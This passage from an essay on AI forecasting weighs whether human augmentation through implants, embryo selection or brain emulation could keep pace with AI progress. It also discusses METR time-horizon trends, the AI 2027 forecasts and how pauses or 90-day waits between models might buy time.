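In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people with cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car, but argue that the technology would arrive long after the car, even if work on the horse had started 2 to 20 years before the first mass-market car. They add that if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, and do it ten thousand times faster.

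The analogy illustrates their claim about timing, but the evidence has to come from rates of progress, which mostly support the claim. Neuralink took nearly three years to go from its first recipient to just over 30, while METR's time horizon doubled several times. The analogy is less useful for judgement and other work where AI still trails, because a person still adds a good deal to an agent that fails at half of its tasks, while a horse adds nothing to a car. People also have some say in how much AI gets built, whereas horses had none in how many cars were built.

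On the other side, Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging with machines among the most promising medium-term proposals, but for the long term they preferred AI that learns human values or has a humanlike design. Musk and Kennedy hoped for something more lasting, but neither explained how the human part would improve as fast as the machine. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti give a better argument for lasting partnership. Their argument, which doesn't depend on augmentation, is that some essential tasks may stay with people for decades.

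Niplav considers another way a partnership could last. Developers who didn't trust an AI with some kinds of thinking, such as long-term planning, could leave those to people. People with implants would make the plans, and the AI would handle the short-term steps. This would keep people in the system for safety, but the partnership would probably lose to a system that did its own planning, unless everyone accepted the same restriction.

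The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They brought their dates forward mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

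The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition leaves out hybrids of people and AI. Deep Blue met a similar standard in chess in 1997, and hybrids continued to do well for at least ten more years. So even if the forecast is right, the hybrid period in AI research could continue past 2027, though at the current pace of AI progress the extra time might be months.

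Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. She describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) how a new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, although the plausible range was 5 to 66. By November the figure was about a working week, near the top of her range. Lifland's group now infers from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August 2026 the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

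By that measure, reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but by Naam's measure the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long. Both can be true, because in a hybrid period AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal while people still deal with its frequent failures. Licklider's estimate of 15 useful years for human-computer partnership, by contrast, proved far too short, so forecasters haven't always erred in the same direction.

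### What would slowing AI change?

The time gained from any improvement in people is proportional to T, so halving the speed of AI progress would double it. A full halt would do more, because people could improve while AI did not. But a slowdown helps only if it lasts long enough for some method of augmentation to mature.

Yudkowsky and Soares want both a halt to AI research and human augmentation, but they say augmentation is no substitute for the halt. They hope smarter people could help humanity find a way out of the danger. This goal is much less demanding than competing with a superintelligence, since augmentation only has to produce people able to solve a very hard problem before research resumes, however long that takes.

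Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) is much milder. Amodei opposes a general pause but would, among other rules, have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every doubling required a separate 90-day wait and progress stopped during the wait, the doubling time T would rise from 3.6 months to 6.6, and a fourfold boost would last 13 months instead of 7. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and one new model might bring several doublings at once.

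| Slowdown | Methods that could benefit |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days between models | Training, better checking procedures, better software for working with AI |
| About 5 to 10 years | Implants, if trials go well and move on to healthy people |
| About 20 to 30 years | Embryo selection |
| Unknown, probably decades | Whole-brain emulation |

The periods for implants and emulation are guesses, since nobody has shown that either can enhance a healthy person. The top row is more reliable, because a hospital could adopt a new procedure, like the one Everett and colleagues designed, within a few months. At present, a new model may arrive before anyone has worked out how to use the last one well. But covering the 20 years that embryo selection needs would take about 80 consecutive 90-day waits.

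The scope of a halt matters as well as its length. Typing implants and brain mapping rely on AI software, so a ban on all AI research would slow them, while a ban on training more powerful general models might not.

Support for some kind of slowdown now extends into AI companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki of OpenAI has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, mainly because they think companies don't yet know how to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims.

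The end of a pause could undo much of what people had gained. If chips kept getting cheaper while companies couldn't train larger models, several years of price drops might let a company train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. An immediate fourfold jump in AI capability would cancel a fourfold boost to people. To protect the gain, an agreement would also have to limit how quickly companies could scale up afterwards.
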